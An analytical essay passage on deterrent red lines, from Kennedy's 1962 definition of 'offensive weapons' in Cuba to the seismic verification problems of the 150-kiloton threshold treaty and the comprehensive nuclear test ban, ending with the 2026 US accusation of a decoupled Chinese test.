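They also removed a promise to confine Cuba's armed strength "to that island". Bundy had noticed that Cuban patrol boats could lawfully sail the high seas, so the promise would have committed Kennedy to stopping them. Rusk supplied the wording for the threat, which originally included the phrase "the greatest questions".

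### Five things that were absent

The final text, *Statement on Cuba* (Kennedy, 1962), reported anti-aircraft missiles with a range of 25 miles, torpedo boats carrying ship-to-ship missiles with a range of 15 miles, and about 3,500 Soviet technicians on the island or on their way. It then listed five things of which there was no evidence and warned, "Were it to be otherwise, the gravest issues would arise." By October, four of the five were present in some form.

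| Absent, according to the statement | In Cuba in October 1962 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| An organized combat force from the Soviet bloc | About 41,000 Soviet troops | Most left over time, and a brigade stayed |
| Military bases provided to Russia | Missile sites under Soviet command | Soviet crews dismantled the nuclear missile sites |
| A violation of the treaty on the American naval base at Guantánamo | None | Nothing to remove |
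| Offensive ground-to-ground missiles | Missiles that could reach Washington, and short-range ones | The longer-range missiles left, and short-range ones stayed |
| Other significant offensive capability | Il-28 bombers and MiG fighters | The bombers left after a dispute, and the fighters stayed |

Ground-to-ground missiles worked as a trigger partly because none had been seen in Cuba before, so the first long-range missile would stand out more than another MiG. The missiles were also large and needed launch sites, which a U-2 could photograph from 70,000 feet. Soldiers on both sides already sorted missiles by what they were built to hit, so an American and a Soviet officer would have independently classed the same weapons as ground-to-ground.

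"Significant offensive capability" had none of these advantages. Observers had to add up fighters, boats and guns and decide when the total mattered. Reporters raised this difficulty on 13 September, when Kennedy (1962), in *The President's News Conference*, promised to do "whatever must be done" if Cuba became "an offensive military base of significant capacity for the Soviet Union". One asked when the build-up would stop being defensive, and whether that would take an overt act. Kennedy referred him to the previous week's statement. Another asked whether Kennedy had set himself any rule for deciding. Kennedy said he would consult the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, and judge each new piece of information as it came in. Moscow couldn't have worked out from that answer which shipment would cross the line, though deciding this way may be sensible government.

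From the air, detecting an "organized combat force" was a matter of counting, although the term sounds more like a category than a quantity. On 4 September Marshall Carter, the acting head of the CIA, explained that the agency had counted about 500 Soviet military technicians until the latest influx, and then found 3,000 more within weeks. The men who run an anti-aircraft battery are both technicians and soldiers, and many of the troops travelled in civilian clothes. According to The New York Review of Books, the force that Moscow planned to send included four motorized regiments and two tank battalions, which would be an organized combat force by any definition. The Americans underestimated its size throughout the crisis.

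When American officials did recognise combat units, they did not treat them like the missiles. The Soviet Union eventually withdrew most of the troops, but more because of its worsening relations with Castro than because of American threats.

### Purpose against type

The Soviet government answered on 11 September that the arms sent to Cuba were "designed exclusively for defensive purposes", and that its rockets were powerful enough that it had no need to look for launch sites beyond Soviet borders. On 18 October Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, told Kennedy in the White House that Soviet aid served only to help Cuba defend itself, and that training Cubans to use defensive arms was "by no means offensive". Kennedy already had the photographs but did not mention them. He did read Gromyko the statement of 4 September.

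Khrushchev explained his reasoning most fully in a private letter to Kennedy on 26 October. He argued that a cannon is defensive when it guards a border and offensive when an army masses it with troops to clear the way for an advance. He said the same was true of missiles, since only soldiers could invade a country and the missiles in Cuba had no invading army behind them. On this view, whether a weapon of any type is offensive depends on why its owner put it there.

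The argument was self-serving but had some substance. Castro had reason to fear an invasion, since the United States had backed one by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. American practice also supported Khrushchev's argument. On 16 October, puzzling over Soviet motives, Kennedy said it was as if the United States had suddenly put a large number of medium-range missiles in Turkey, which would be "goddamn dangerous". "Well, we did, Mr. President," Bundy replied. Washington regarded those missiles as part of the defence of Europe.

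Purpose is still a poor trigger, because it cannot be photographed and the accused side can always claim a defensive one. If purpose decided the matter, no shipment could cross the line, and the enforcer would have to wait for an attack. Kennedy's category at least let outsiders check the claim. The Soviet statement had also gone beyond purpose by saying that Moscow had no need of missile sites abroad. Kennedy could therefore accuse the Soviets of making a false statement, which was an easier charge to make than aggression. In his speech on 22 October, reprinted in the CIA's *Presidential Statements Concerning Cuba Before the Discovery of the Missiles*, he quoted the September statement and Gromyko's assurance and called each false.

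### Matching the photographs to the line

Kennedy learned of the missile sites on the morning of 16 October. *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, Naftali and Zelikow's edited transcript of that evening's discussion, shows how much the participants relied on the category of "offensive weapons" when the facts were uncertain.

Carter reported three sites with four launchers each and said the missiles probably had a range of 1,100 miles. Analysts inferred the range partly because they could not see in the pictures the liquid oxygen or radar guidance that a shorter-range Soviet missile needed. Bundy warned that a bad guess would be catastrophic and kept asking how anyone knew what a given Soviet missile could do. Carter said the equipment matched installations the United States had identified inside the Soviet Union. American intelligence had also followed Soviet test firings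 for two years, compared the missiles' dimensions with those of American ones, and received secret material from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer.

Rusk offered a cruder check. He asked whether any 65-foot Soviet missile had a range of only 15 miles, and Carter said no. McNamara had spent part of the day trying to prove that these were not medium-range missiles, and had failed. He still considered 600, 900 and 1,100 miles all to be guesses. (Carter had also concluded that the missiles burned solid fuel. They actually used liquid propellants that could be stored without refrigeration, though he was about right on range.)

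If the September statement had banned missiles with a range above 1,000 miles, this meeting would have had to decide whether the missiles in Cuba exceeded that limit, and its experts could not tell. The actual statement set no range limit, so the conclusion was the same for each of McNamara's three figures. Edwin Martin, the State Department's senior official for Latin America, called the deployment "a breach of two of the points" that Kennedy had made public, those on ground-to-ground missiles and Soviet bases.

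The advisers then used the line to choose a response. The Joint Chiefs wanted to bomb airfields, aircraft and anti-aircraft sites along with the missiles, and said they would rather do nothing than attack the missiles alone. Bundy preferred the smaller strike because "the punishment fits the crime". The United States would be doing only what it had warned it would do, and would spare the weapons it had publicly said it could live with. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, suggested telling Khrushchev and Castro that such a strike merely fulfilled the earlier statements. The September list therefore restrained the United States as well. Kennedy had described anti-aircraft missiles as tolerable, so he would have found it awkward to explain bombing them, even though they threatened American pilots.

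Kennedy wished he had never drawn the line. "Last month I should have said that we don't care," he told the meeting. But he had said that the United States would not allow the missiles, and he thought its risks would increase if the Soviets sent them anyway and it did nothing. He did not believe they changed much militarily, because the Soviet Union could already destroy the United States with weapons at home. The Joint Chiefs had told McNamara that the missiles altered the strategic balance "substantially", but McNamara's own view was "not at all".

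McNamara therefore called the missiles mainly a domestic political problem, created by the promise to act if Cuba gained an offensive capability. "We said we'd act. Well, how will we act?" he asked. He proposed watching the island constantly, stopping further weapons at sea, and threatening the Soviet Union with a full nuclear strike if anyone prepared to launch from Cuba. He admitted that this was not a perfect solution but argued that it satisfied the promise without an attack on Cuba. Six days later Kennedy announced a very similar plan.

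Hellman, a Stanford engineer who writes about nuclear risk, says that Kennedy and Khrushchev each drew lines in the month before the crisis that later limited their options. The transcript supports this for Kennedy. He might have acted without the September statement, given the pressure from Congress, but he clearly thought it had made inaction more damaging.

### The word becomes a list

In his speech on 22 October Kennedy announced a "quarantine", a blockade limited to offensive military equipment. Ships' officers could not enforce an adjective. They had to know which crates to turn back, and the proclamation that Kennedy signed the next day told them. It prohibited:

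- surface-to-surface missiles
- bomber aircraft
- bombs, air-to-surface rockets and guided missiles
- warheads for any of these weapons
- mechanical or electronic equipment to support or operate them
- any other class of material that the Secretary of Defense might add later.

Unlike the 4 September statement, this list named the missiles without the word "offensive", so no one had to ask about range or intention. It omitted fighters, tanks and anti-aircraft missiles, so they could pass. The last item still gave Washington room to change its mind.

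The list also added bombers, which had not been named in September, although Kennedy had mentioned them in his speech the night before. The Il-28 was an old twin-engined jet that could carry a nuclear bomb as far as the southeastern United States. When Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to remove weapons from Cuba, he called them the weapons that Kennedy described as offensive. He thus avoided conceding that they were offensive, but he also let the Americans decide which weapons he had promised to remove.

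The Americans used the opportunity early in November, when Adlai Stevenson, their ambassador to the United Nations, gave the Soviet negotiator Anastas Mikoyan a list that included the Il-28s and the missile-carrying torpedo boats. Khrushchev complained that the Americans were adding demands after the bargain. He wrote that the bombers were obsolete and could not operate over enemy territory without fighter cover. Castro also objected, and regarded the aircraft as Cuban.

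The claim that the torpedo boats were offensive weapons was weaker, since Kennedy's September statement had reported them and placed them among the things that did not raise the gravest issues. The United States let the boats stay, but it insisted that the bombers leave and kept the quarantine in force. American preparations to invade Cuba peaked on 15 November, according to *The Missiles of November, December, January, February* (Coleman, 2007). On 20 November Kennedy announced that Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw the bombers within 30 days, and he lifted the quarantine. The planes left in December.

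It was also unclear whether "offensive" weapons included short-range missiles. Cuba still held Soviet Lunas, battlefield surface-to-surface missiles that could carry nuclear warheads but could not reach any American city. Read literally, the quarantine list covered them. On 17 November John McCone, the director of the CIA, warned Kennedy and former President Eisenhower that the United States still had a "missiles in Cuba" problem, with at least four kinds of short-range missile on the island. These threatened Guantánamo and ships near the coast, and would have threatened any invasion force.

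Kennedy accepted the risk. Coleman argues that he did so knowingly, contrary to the popular account that the Americans learned only decades later that they might have met nuclear weapons on the beaches. American officials had no proof that the Lunas' warheads were in Cuba, but assumed they were. Critics in Congress meanwhile accused the White House of overlooking a Soviet base. In practice, therefore, Washington enforced an unannounced range limit, somewhere between a missile that could hit Guantánamo and one that could hit Florida. Those ranges were far enough apart that nobody had to determine the exact limit.

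Castro refused to admit inspectors, so the United States had to rely on its own aircraft and on counting missiles aboard departing ships. Doubts persisted for months, and Rusk wondered aloud whether the promised withdrawal might be "a gigantic hoax".

### Eleven red lines in one crisis

Altman's dissertation on the four weaknesses in red lines used the Cuban crisis as one of its two case studies. He later used declassified records to count eleven red lines in the crisis. He uses them to correct the common beliefs that a deterrent line has to be clear in every respect and that a state loses its credibility if it fails to punish a violation.

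He separates the clarity of the demand from the clarity of the consequence. States often do best with a clear demand and a vague threat, and Kennedy's statement roughly fits. The reference to ground-to-ground missiles made clear what Moscow had to avoid, while "the gravest issues would arise" did not commit Washington to any particular response. On 4 September this vagueness was unavoidable because, as McNamara had pointed out, there was no agreed plan. In October it allowed Kennedy to spend a week moving from air strikes towards a blockade. Because he had not promised a heavier punishment, the blockade did not look like a retreat. The drawback is that an opponent can hope that a vague threat means only a protest note and a debate at the United Nations.

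Altman applies the advice about clear demands only to lines that do not already fall at an obvious stopping place, such as a border. Anti-aircraft and ground-to-ground missiles are different, but without a statement Khrushchev could not have been certain that Washington would accept the former and refuse the latter. Some evidence from economic sanctions also suggests that clear demands work better. In a dataset covering 1971 to 2000, 74% of threats specified what the target had to do, and these succeeded more often. Only 47% specified the consequences.

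Altman's second argument concerns the period just after a violation, when the violator has reason to fear punishment but doesn't yet know whether it is coming. He calls this a "window of credibility". Instead of punishing the violation or letting it pass, a state can offer to hold back in return for concessions. If the state waits, its leverage fades along with the violator's fear.

The whole crisis can be read this way. Khrushchev had broken the September line, and Kennedy got the missiles removed without bombing them, by using the danger that he might. Something similar happened on a smaller scale on 27 October, when a Soviet anti-aircraft missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had planned to bomb the site responsible if this happened, but he held off. That evening Robert Kennedy raised the shootdown with the Soviet ambassador while pressing for an answer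 by the next day. Khrushchev gave way on the 28th.

Fear was only part of what moved Khrushchev. Kennedy had also promised not to invade Cuba and, secretly, to remove the American missiles from Turkey. Because all of these factors were present at once, one crisis cannot show how much the window mattered. The eleven lines in this confrontation are not eleven independent tests either, because the same few people drew and broke them under the same fear of nuclear war.

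### Too late to deter

The September line failed to keep missiles out of Cuba. Bundy pointed out on 16 October that Moscow had almost certainly made the decision before Kennedy spoke, and later evidence confirms that Khrushchev had settled on the deployment by early summer. Kennedy wondered whether waiting until September had been a mistake. A warning in the spring would at least have reached Khrushchev while he could still easily change his mind.

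The timing only partly excuses the red line's failure, since the ships could have turned round, as several did in October when the quarantine began. "They didn't change it," Dillon said of the Soviet decision. Three days after the 4 September statement, Khrushchev went further and approved sending battlefield nuclear weapons to the force in Cuba, apparently because he now thought an American invasion more likely. The warning may therefore have made an invasion more dangerous for American troops.

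The warning may also have reassured Washington. On 19 September American intelligence agencies concluded that nuclear missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but that Moscow was unlikely to risk putting them there. McCone disagreed. He could not see why the Soviets would ring the island with anti-aircraft missiles unless they had something there to protect.

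The line did much more for the American response. It gave Kennedy a public reason to act and a ready description of the offence, and it made doing nothing so damaging that he regretted the commitment. Khrushchev could see this too. Without the September statements, a blockade over weapons that McNamara thought militarily unimportant would have been harder to justify to allies, who had lived within range of Soviet missiles for years. By the end of 1962 the line also had a record of enforcement, which it had lacked in September.

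### Cienfuegos and the brigade

Kennedy and Khrushchev never put their settlement into a treaty, and later disputes were about what it covered. In September 1970 American aircraft photographed new construction and a Soviet submarine tender, a ship that services submarines, at the Cuban port of Cienfuegos. Missiles on submarines at sea were not in Cuba, and Soviet warships could lawfully visit a friendly port. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would regard a base for missile submarines with the utmost seriousness.

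Moscow denied that it was building a submarine base at Cienfuegos, and the port did not become a regular base for such boats. But Soviet submarines kept visiting Cuban ports, including a nuclear-powered boat with cruise missiles in 1971 and a diesel boat with ballistic missiles in 1972. Each stayed for a limited time and so counted as a visit. The line against a base held, though the difference between a base and a long visit is a matter of degree, and the Soviet navy tested it.

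The troops became an issue again in August 1979, when Senator Frank Church announced that the Soviet Union had a combat brigade of two to three thousand men in Cuba. He demanded its removal, and President Jimmy Carter said that the status quo was not acceptable. The Soviet government replied that the unit ran a training centre and had been there for seventeen years. American analysts found in their files that a unit of this kind had been in Cuba since 1962. It was a remnant of the "organized combat force" that Kennedy had said was not there.

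Carter had no good way to enforce a red line that his predecessors had left unenforced for so long. On 1 October he accepted Soviet assurances that the unit was no threat, and announced closer surveillance and a new military headquarters in Florida. The episode embarrassed him and delayed the Senate's consideration of the SALT II arms treaty. The last of the brigade's soldiers left Cuba in 1993.

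## Banning nuclear test explosions instead of limiting their size

Kennedy's red line on Cuba was based on the type of weapon. Governments have tried several kinds of line for nuclear tests. They banned tests in certain places in 1963, tests above a certain size in 1974, and all test explosions in 1996. The threat behind a test ban, which is mostly implied, is that if one party breaks it, the others may start testing again.

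The size, or yield, of a nuclear test matters because it affects what a state can learn from it. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025) describes a progression of designs from simple fission bombs to "boosted" ones, then two-stage thermonuclear warheads. A state that wanted thermonuclear warheads light enough for long-range missiles would probably need several tests of many kilotons each before it trusted them. The association campaigns for a complete ban, but it takes this judgment largely from a 2012 study by the US National Academy of Sciences.

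### The 1963 ban by place

Kennedy wanted to ban all tests. Seismometers could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union. The Americans came down to seven inspections a year, the Soviets offered three, and the talks stalled.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then left underground tests out of the ban. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. These could be detected without inspectors, because aircraft could collect the radioactive debris far away and satellites could detect the flash. The three countries never tested above ground again. France and China did not join, and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

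The treaty also forbids any underground explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders, and compliance with this clause was a matter of degree. Underground tests sometimes leaked, and each superpower accused the other of letting debris escape, but neither thought a leak was reason enough to abandon the treaty.

The ban did a good deal for public health. It did little to slow the arms race because it put no limit on yield. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) points out that the nuclear powers went on developing new weapons underground. In 1971 the United States exploded a warhead of about five megatons beneath an Alaskan island. The Arms Control Association counts 2,056 test explosions between 1945 and 2017, 1,528 of them underground.

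### A limit of 150 kilotons

Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, from 31 March 1976. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to individual peaceful explosions, since an outsider cannot tell a canal-digging device from a warhead. The two governments did not ratify the treaties until 1990, but both said they would respect the limit.

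Designers cannot predict the yield of a new device exactly, so the two sides recorded an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches of the limit a year would not count as violations, but they did not define "slight".

Measurement was a much bigger problem. American seismologists had to estimate the yield of a Soviet explosion from the shaking it caused thousands of miles away. The usual measure of that shaking is body-wave magnitude, written mb, which comes from the compressional waves that travel through the Earth's interior. It rises with the logarithm of the yield, so each tenfold increase in yield adds roughly the same amount to the magnitude, though that amount depends on the rock.

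Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give the standard formulas for the two main test sites, with the yield Y in kilotons. The one for Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, comes from work by Frode Ringdal and colleagues published in 1992:

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

The one for Nevada, from J. R. Murphy in 1981, applies to well-packed explosions below the water table:

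mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

The rock under Semipalatinsk is old and stable and carries seismic waves well. Nevada lies in a tectonically active region, where the Earth's upper layers absorb more of them. An explosion at Semipalatinsk therefore registers a larger magnitude at distant stations than one of the same yield in Nevada, by about half a magnitude unit at small yields and 0.4 at 150 kilotons.

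Suppose the Soviet Union tests a device of exactly 150 kilotons. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or 6.08. An analyst who has only the Nevada formula would calculate log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, which is a yield of about 467 kilotons. The lawful test would seem to be three times the limit. By the same calculation, any Soviet test above about 44 kilotons would have seemed to break the treaty.

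American analysts were not that naive. They knew that the rock differed and subtracted a correction from Soviet magnitudes before working out the yield. But they disagreed about how big the correction should be, and small changes in it had large effects. For a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons, the two formulas give the following:

| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
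|---|---|
| None | 467 |
| 0.1 | 351 |
| 0.2 | 264 |
| 0.3 | 199 |
| 0.4 | 150 |

From the same seismogram, an analyst who chose 0.2 would report a gross violation and one who chose 0.4 would report perfect compliance. Even with the right formula, a magnitude error of up to 0.1 could make a 150-kiloton test look like anything from 110 to 204 kilotons.

A similar argument had come up in 1960, during earlier talks on a test ban. The Soviet delegation reported that 660 tons of chemical explosive, fired underground in Kyrgyzstan, had produced the same seismic signal as a 5-kiloton explosion in Nevada. Albert Latter, an American physicist, would not believe it without confirming details. Khalturin and colleagues think the report is understandable now that the difference between the sites is known. Their two formulas make the 660 tons equivalent to about 3 kilotons in Nevada, more than half the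 Soviet figure.

### Charges of cheating

From 1984, Ronald Reagan's administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit, while admitting that the evidence was ambiguous. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, arguments over Soviet cheating were then holding up the treaty in the Senate.

Many seismologists thought that the charge was wrong. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed the charge to a failure to allow properly for the geology of the two sites. Other researchers checked the Soviet yields using surface waves, which travel along the Earth's outer layers and are much less affected by the deep rock. They found that the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 had almost the same yield, close to 150 kilotons. Soviet engineers were apparently designing up to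 the limit, as one would expect with such a limit. Testing at the limit was also the behaviour most likely to look like cheating, because half of all honest but uncertain estimates of such a test's yield will be above the limit.

The treaty's protocol required each side to give the other the yields and geology of some past tests, so that the other could calibrate its seismometers. This data might have reassured the Senate, which would not ratify the treaty because it doubted that the limit could be verified. But the two sides were to exchange the data only when they exchanged ratifications.

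In 1988 the two governments worked around this problem with the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk in September. The Americans favoured a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower an electrical cable down a hole drilled close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom upwards, and instruments at the surface time electrical pulses to track how much is left. The speed of the crushing gives the speed of the shock wave, from which scientists calculate the yield. The method avoids the long path through the Earth that had caused the trouble.

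A new protocol in 1990 made such measurements routine. Either side could measure the other's tests on site if their planned yield was above 50 kilotons, and could inspect the rock for those above 35. Each side could also record the other's larger tests at seismic stations inside the testing country. Both governments ratified the treaty, and it entered into force in December 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test that October.

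With exchanged data and cables down boreholes, the two sides could eventually have policed a limit of 150 kilotons reasonably well. Ringdal (1989) found that another type of wave, which travels through the crust, could give very accurate yields for Semipalatinsk, using tests whose yields Soviet scientists had by then disclosed. But reaching that point took sixteen years, a thaw in the Cold War and access to each other's most secret sites, and the two sides still had to announce in advance how big each test would be.

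### Why zero is easier

Under a ban on all tests, an enforcer has to establish only that an explosion happened and that it was nuclear, whatever the rock.

North Korea's largest test, in September 2017, shows why it can be easier to tell whether a country has broken a ban than a size limit. South Korean officials put the yield at about 50 kilotons and the Japanese defence ministry at about 160. Under a limit of 150 kilotons, two governments on the same side would have disagreed about whether North Korea had broken it. They didn't have to agree on the yield, because both were sure that there had been a nuclear explosion. The UN Security Council tightened sanctions eight days later. North Korea has never signed the test ban treaty, but Security Council resolutions had already forbidden it to test.

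A limit of zero also solved a bargaining problem. During the negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which began in 1994, the nuclear powers wanted exceptions for small tests, from a few pounds of TNT equivalent to hundreds of tons, depending on what each country's laboratories hoped to do. Any of these figures would have suited one country better than the others. In 1995 Bill Clinton's administration decided to insist on banning even the smallest explosions, which the Arms Control Association calls a key breakthrough. Schelling's exercise with the written limits predicts roughly this result.

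The resulting treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva negotiated the text, but India blocked its adoption there because the Conference works by consensus. The treaty's supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

Enforcing a ban still requires telling nuclear explosions from the many chemical ones. Khalturin and colleagues describe an early fear that mining would swamp the monitors, because industrialized countries set off thousands of large blasts a year. Seismometers turned out to detect about a hundred times fewer blasts than predicted. Miners usually fire their charges in a rapid sequence, which shakes the ground much less than one big charge would. The signal is typically 1.5 to 2 magnitude units weaker, so a mining blast looks at least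 a hundred times smaller than it is. False alarms are therefore much rarer than people once expected, which matters to enforcers who must each judge whether the others are convinced.

The treaty's monitoring network also gives governments common evidence. Its sensors send their data to a centre in Vienna that shares it with all the signatories, so each government knows what the others have received. The network includes seismometers, stations that detect sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, and stations that sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Radioactive gas is the best evidence that an explosion was nuclear, but a well-sealed underground test may release none.

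### What counts as a nuclear explosion

The treaty does not define "nuclear explosion", which matters when an experiment releases very little nuclear energy. Weapon laboratories squeeze plutonium with chemical explosives to study how it behaves. Some atoms split and release neutrons, which may split others. If each split causes on average fewer than one more, the reaction dies out and the experiment is "subcritical". If each causes more than one, the reaction grows and the experiment is "supercritical". Specialists call a supercritical experiment that releases only a tiny amount of nuclear energy "hydronuclear".

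The United States interprets the ban as prohibiting supercritical experiments and allowing subcritical ones. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty understand the ban this way. In 2017 Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, co-wrote an essay describing the ban as applying "whatever the yield".

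American opponents of the treaty have long replied that an understanding outside the text is weak protection, and that Russia and China might privately allow themselves more. Ryabkov's phrase does not fully resolve this objection, because a government could accept that every explosion is banned, whatever its yield, and still hold that an experiment releasing less energy than its own chemical explosive is not a nuclear explosion. The United States took much the same view during a testing moratorium between 1958 and 1961, when Los Alamos secretly carried out about 35 hydronuclear experiments, each designed to release no more than the energy of four pounds of TNT. The government did not regard them as breaking the moratorium.

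A subcritical chain reaction fades and a supercritical one grows, so the line between them is less arbitrary than a 150-kiloton limit and at least as precise. Yet even a subcritical experiment releases a little nuclear energy, so "zero yield" does not literally mean zero. More seriously, outsiders cannot tell which kind of experiment took place. Both kinds use similar equipment in sealed tunnels, and a release equal to four pounds of TNT is less than 1/250,000 of the 500 tons that the monitoring network can reliably detect.

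### What the sensors can detect

The 500-ton figure comes from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs the network. On 6 February 2026, CTBTO (2026) said that the system could detect explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima yield, and had detected all six North Korean tests. The network had 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. The organization had sounded more confident on 30 October 2025, when CTBTO (2025) said that the system "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet".

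The smallest test that seismologists can detect depends on where it takes place. Ringdal estimated in 1989 that one group of seismometers in Norway could detect tests at Semipalatinsk of 100 tons or less. At former test sites, where seismologists can compare a new signal with records of old explosions, the limit may be a few tons or lower, according to a 2020 report cited in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026). Elsewhere the limit can be higher. India announced two tests of less than a kiloton on 13 May 1998, and foreign seismologists found no trace of them.

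A state can also hide a test by "decoupling", which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity so that the air inside absorbs much of the shock. The best result on record, in a salt dome, made the explosion look 70 times smaller. Liang cites the National Academy's estimate of 20 to 40 times for hard rock, which would make a 300-ton explosion look like one of 8 to 15 tons. The tester has to dig the cavity unseen, keep the radioactive gas in, and guess how well the decoupling will work, since few people have tried it.

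In practice, the ban is enforceable down to somewhere between a few tons and a few hundred tons, or higher with successful decoupling. Tests below that threshold are useful, though less so than large ones. Liang reports the National Academy's assessment that tests under 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, and that tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help with improved or more compact designs. A hydronuclear experiment would teach a state much less. New types of strategic warhead would still need several explosions of many kilotons, which the sensors would probably detect.

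So a state that cheats in the gap could run only a limited arms race, which is the main argument for living with the gap. In one respect, the gap is also easier for the enforcer to deal with than the margin of error around 150 kilotons. A state caught at 170 kilotons could say that it had meant to stay below the limit and that the measurement was off, but a state that misjudges its cavity and gets caught under a total ban has no such excuse.

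### The June 2020 accusation

In 2019, American officials began to accuse Russia and China of exploiting the gap. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that year that Russia was probably not keeping to zero yield, and the State Department said that China had probably carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018. The department did not call these a violation. The next year it also complained that China was blocking data from seismic sensors on its territory, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM. The department's April 2025 report repeated the charge against Russia but did not mention Chinese testing, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*.

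On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, and had used decoupling to hide its testing (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). The only test date he gave was 22 June 2020. He also repeated that Russia had conducted supercritical tests. Russia and China deny testing. Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the charge "completely groundless" and an excuse for the United States to test.

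Eleven days later DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw gave some of the evidence. A seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event 450 miles away, at the Lop Nur test site in western China. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion (Al Arabiya, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

Other monitors were less sure:

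- On the day of the accusation, the CTBTO said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. On 17 February CTBTO (2026) added that the network had picked up two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and that this data alone could not show what caused them. The two estimated locations are about 60 kilometres apart.
- NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found strong compressional waves and weak shear waves, a pattern typical of explosions. But it warned that an earthquake can look the same when the data come mainly from one good station, and said that it could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

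The Semipalatinsk formula gives a rough yield for the event if it was a nuclear test. With Y in kilotons, a magnitude of 2.75 means log Y = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 = −2.27, or about 5 tons. If China had fired the device in a rock cavity that made it look 20 to 40 times smaller, the true yield would have been about 110 to 220 tons. A yield of 5 tons would suggest a small experiment of limited use, while 110 to 220 tons would fit the American description of tests in the hundreds of tons. The formula comes from much larger explosions at another site, so none of these numbers is reliable. Unknown rock made yield estimates uncertain in the 1980s, and an unknown cavity now does the same for much smaller explosions.

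The United States may have better evidence that it has not published. Tong Zhao, who studies Chinese nuclear policy, told NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that he took the charge seriously, partly because Lop Nur has been very active for years. Yeaw would not say whether there was intelligence beyond the seismic readings. If there is, it does little to persuade other governments, which cannot check it and know that the United States has its own reasons to want to test.

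### The threat to resume testing

On 30 October 2025, Donald Trump announced that he had ordered American nuclear tests "on an equal basis". He said in an interview that Russia and China were testing in secret. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, suggested that he meant "noncritical" tests, which the treaty allows and the United States already does. In February 2026, DiNanno said Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese breaches of their moratoria on tests that produce a yield. AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026) reported that Yeaw said the United States was ready to carry out its own low-yield tests.

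Unlike a limit of zero, testing "on an equal basis" allows the United States to do whatever it believes other countries are doing, and these beliefs rest on the faintest signals that seismometers can record. Russia and China could apply the same rule to American activity in Nevada. Each side would then be matching its estimate of the other's testing, and the limit would change with the estimates. An unproved accusation about tiny explosions can therefore threaten a ban that works well for all larger ones.

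No American nuclear explosion had followed by October 2026. On 30 September the US government set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American warheads, called the experiment a success. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) linked it to the accusations against China. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites.

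Visits would address the weak point of the ban. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* also proposes placing extra sensors on or near the old test ranges in Russia, China and the United States, which would allow smaller explosions to be detected where cheating is most likely. Either measure would bring back some of the intrusion the superpowers accepted in 1988, but neither would distinguish a subcritical experiment from a barely supercritical one unless the instruments were very close.

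### A treaty not yet in force

The CTBT provides for short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, and an inspection of Lop Nur might have found radioactive gas or a collapsed cavity. But inspections can begin only when the treaty enters into force, which it has not done after thirty years. By the autumn of 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported one of the latest ratifications, by Tonga, and funding problems that threaten the monitoring.

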